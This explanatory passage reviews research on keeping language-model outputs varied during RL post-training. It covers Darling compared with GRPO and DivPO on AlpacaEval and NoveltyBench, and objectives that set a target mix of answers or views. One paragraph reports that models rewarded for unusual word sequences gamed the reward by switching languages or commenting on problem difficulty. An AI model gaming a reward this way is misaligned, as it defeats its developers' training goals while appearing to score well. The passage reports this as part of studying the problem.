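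The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already post-trained, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They compared Darling with ordinary GRPO and with two earlier attempts to preserve variety. One gives a higher reward to answers the model was unlikely to produce. The other, DivPO, is a form of DPO that trains the model toward the most unusual of the good answers. They measured quality by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge, and variety by the number of different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

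| Further training | Quality | Different answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| GRPO with higher rewards for unlikely answers | 45.6 | 3.53 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |

Across the three middle rows, every gain in variety comes with a loss of quality, but Darling beats all three on both measures. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it also beat ordinary GRPO on both, with a win rate of 80.4 instead of 73.3 per cent and 4.26 different answers instead of 2.31. At least on these tests, the trade-off was a limitation of the older methods.

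Rewarding variety accounts for only part of the improvement in quality. Li and colleagues also removed a step from GRPO that divides each advantage by the spread of the rewards, because that step can magnify noise. This change alone brought the smaller model's win rate to 52.6 per cent, and rewarding variety added the last 2.6 points. But with this change alone, the model gave only 2.28 different answers out of ten.

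Darling did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on a set of hard prompts, winning 31.1 per cent of comparisons against 33.9, although the margins of error overlap. The study didn't measure how well the models met exact constraints, and one of the printed examples suggests that this may be a problem. A user asks for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and says they don't need the whole thought process. The original model replies "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, the model suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, but each time it adds several lines of reasons that the user didn't want. The researchers count the different reasons for the two Bellroy answers as variety, though a user might see them as a failure to follow the prompt.

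Models can exploit a reward for variety, as they can any other reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of differences in meaning, models working on mathematics problems began to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. When they used the classifier to reward differences in meaning, the models solved more competition problems than with ordinary GRPO. The share solved on a single attempt rose by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, and the share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

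### Choosing what the variety should look like

Other methods specify the mix of answers that training should produce. GX-Chen and colleagues try to remove the bias that the ideal policy inherits from the reference model when two answers are equally good. If one correct proof is fifteen times as probable as another, a developer can make them equally likely by giving the rarer proof a bonus of

β × ln( π_ref(common proof) / π_ref(rare proof) )

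which here is β × ln 15, or 2.7β. With β = 0.001, the bonus is only 0.0027. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, applies such a bonus to every answer whose reward is high enough and leaves the rest alone. They report that it increases variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on a reward that can tell which answers are good, which is easier to arrange for proofs than for stories.

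Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set a target for how often each point of view should appear. Their objective adds a second penalty, which grows as the model's mix of views departs from the target. They prove that the ideal policy then changes only how often each view appears and leaves the relative probabilities of the answers that express it as they were under ordinary RLHF. Each view's share is proportional to

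(share under RLHF)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the strength of the new penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF produces one view 99 per cent of the time, and the target is an even split. With w = 0.5, the model expresses the two views 91 and 9 per cent of the time. With w = 0.8, the shares are 71 and 29 per cent.

The practical version uses AI judges to decide which prompts call for a range of views and which view each answer expresses. The researchers have tried it in only two settings, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewarded answers on one side of one cultural scale while asking for a specified mix, balanced or otherwise, on another. The model learned the rewarded side, and its mix on the other scale moved closer to the target.

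Nobody has yet used this method on plots, names or sentence structure, but the same arithmetic would apply. The developer would have to decide how often each option should appear. Making all good answers equally likely would stop the model from overusing the name Elara, but it wouldn't reproduce human writing, in which some names and plots are more common than others. For writing to seem natural as well as varied, each choice has to appear about as often as it would in human writing of the same kind, and a developer would have to measure those frequencies before training a model to match them.
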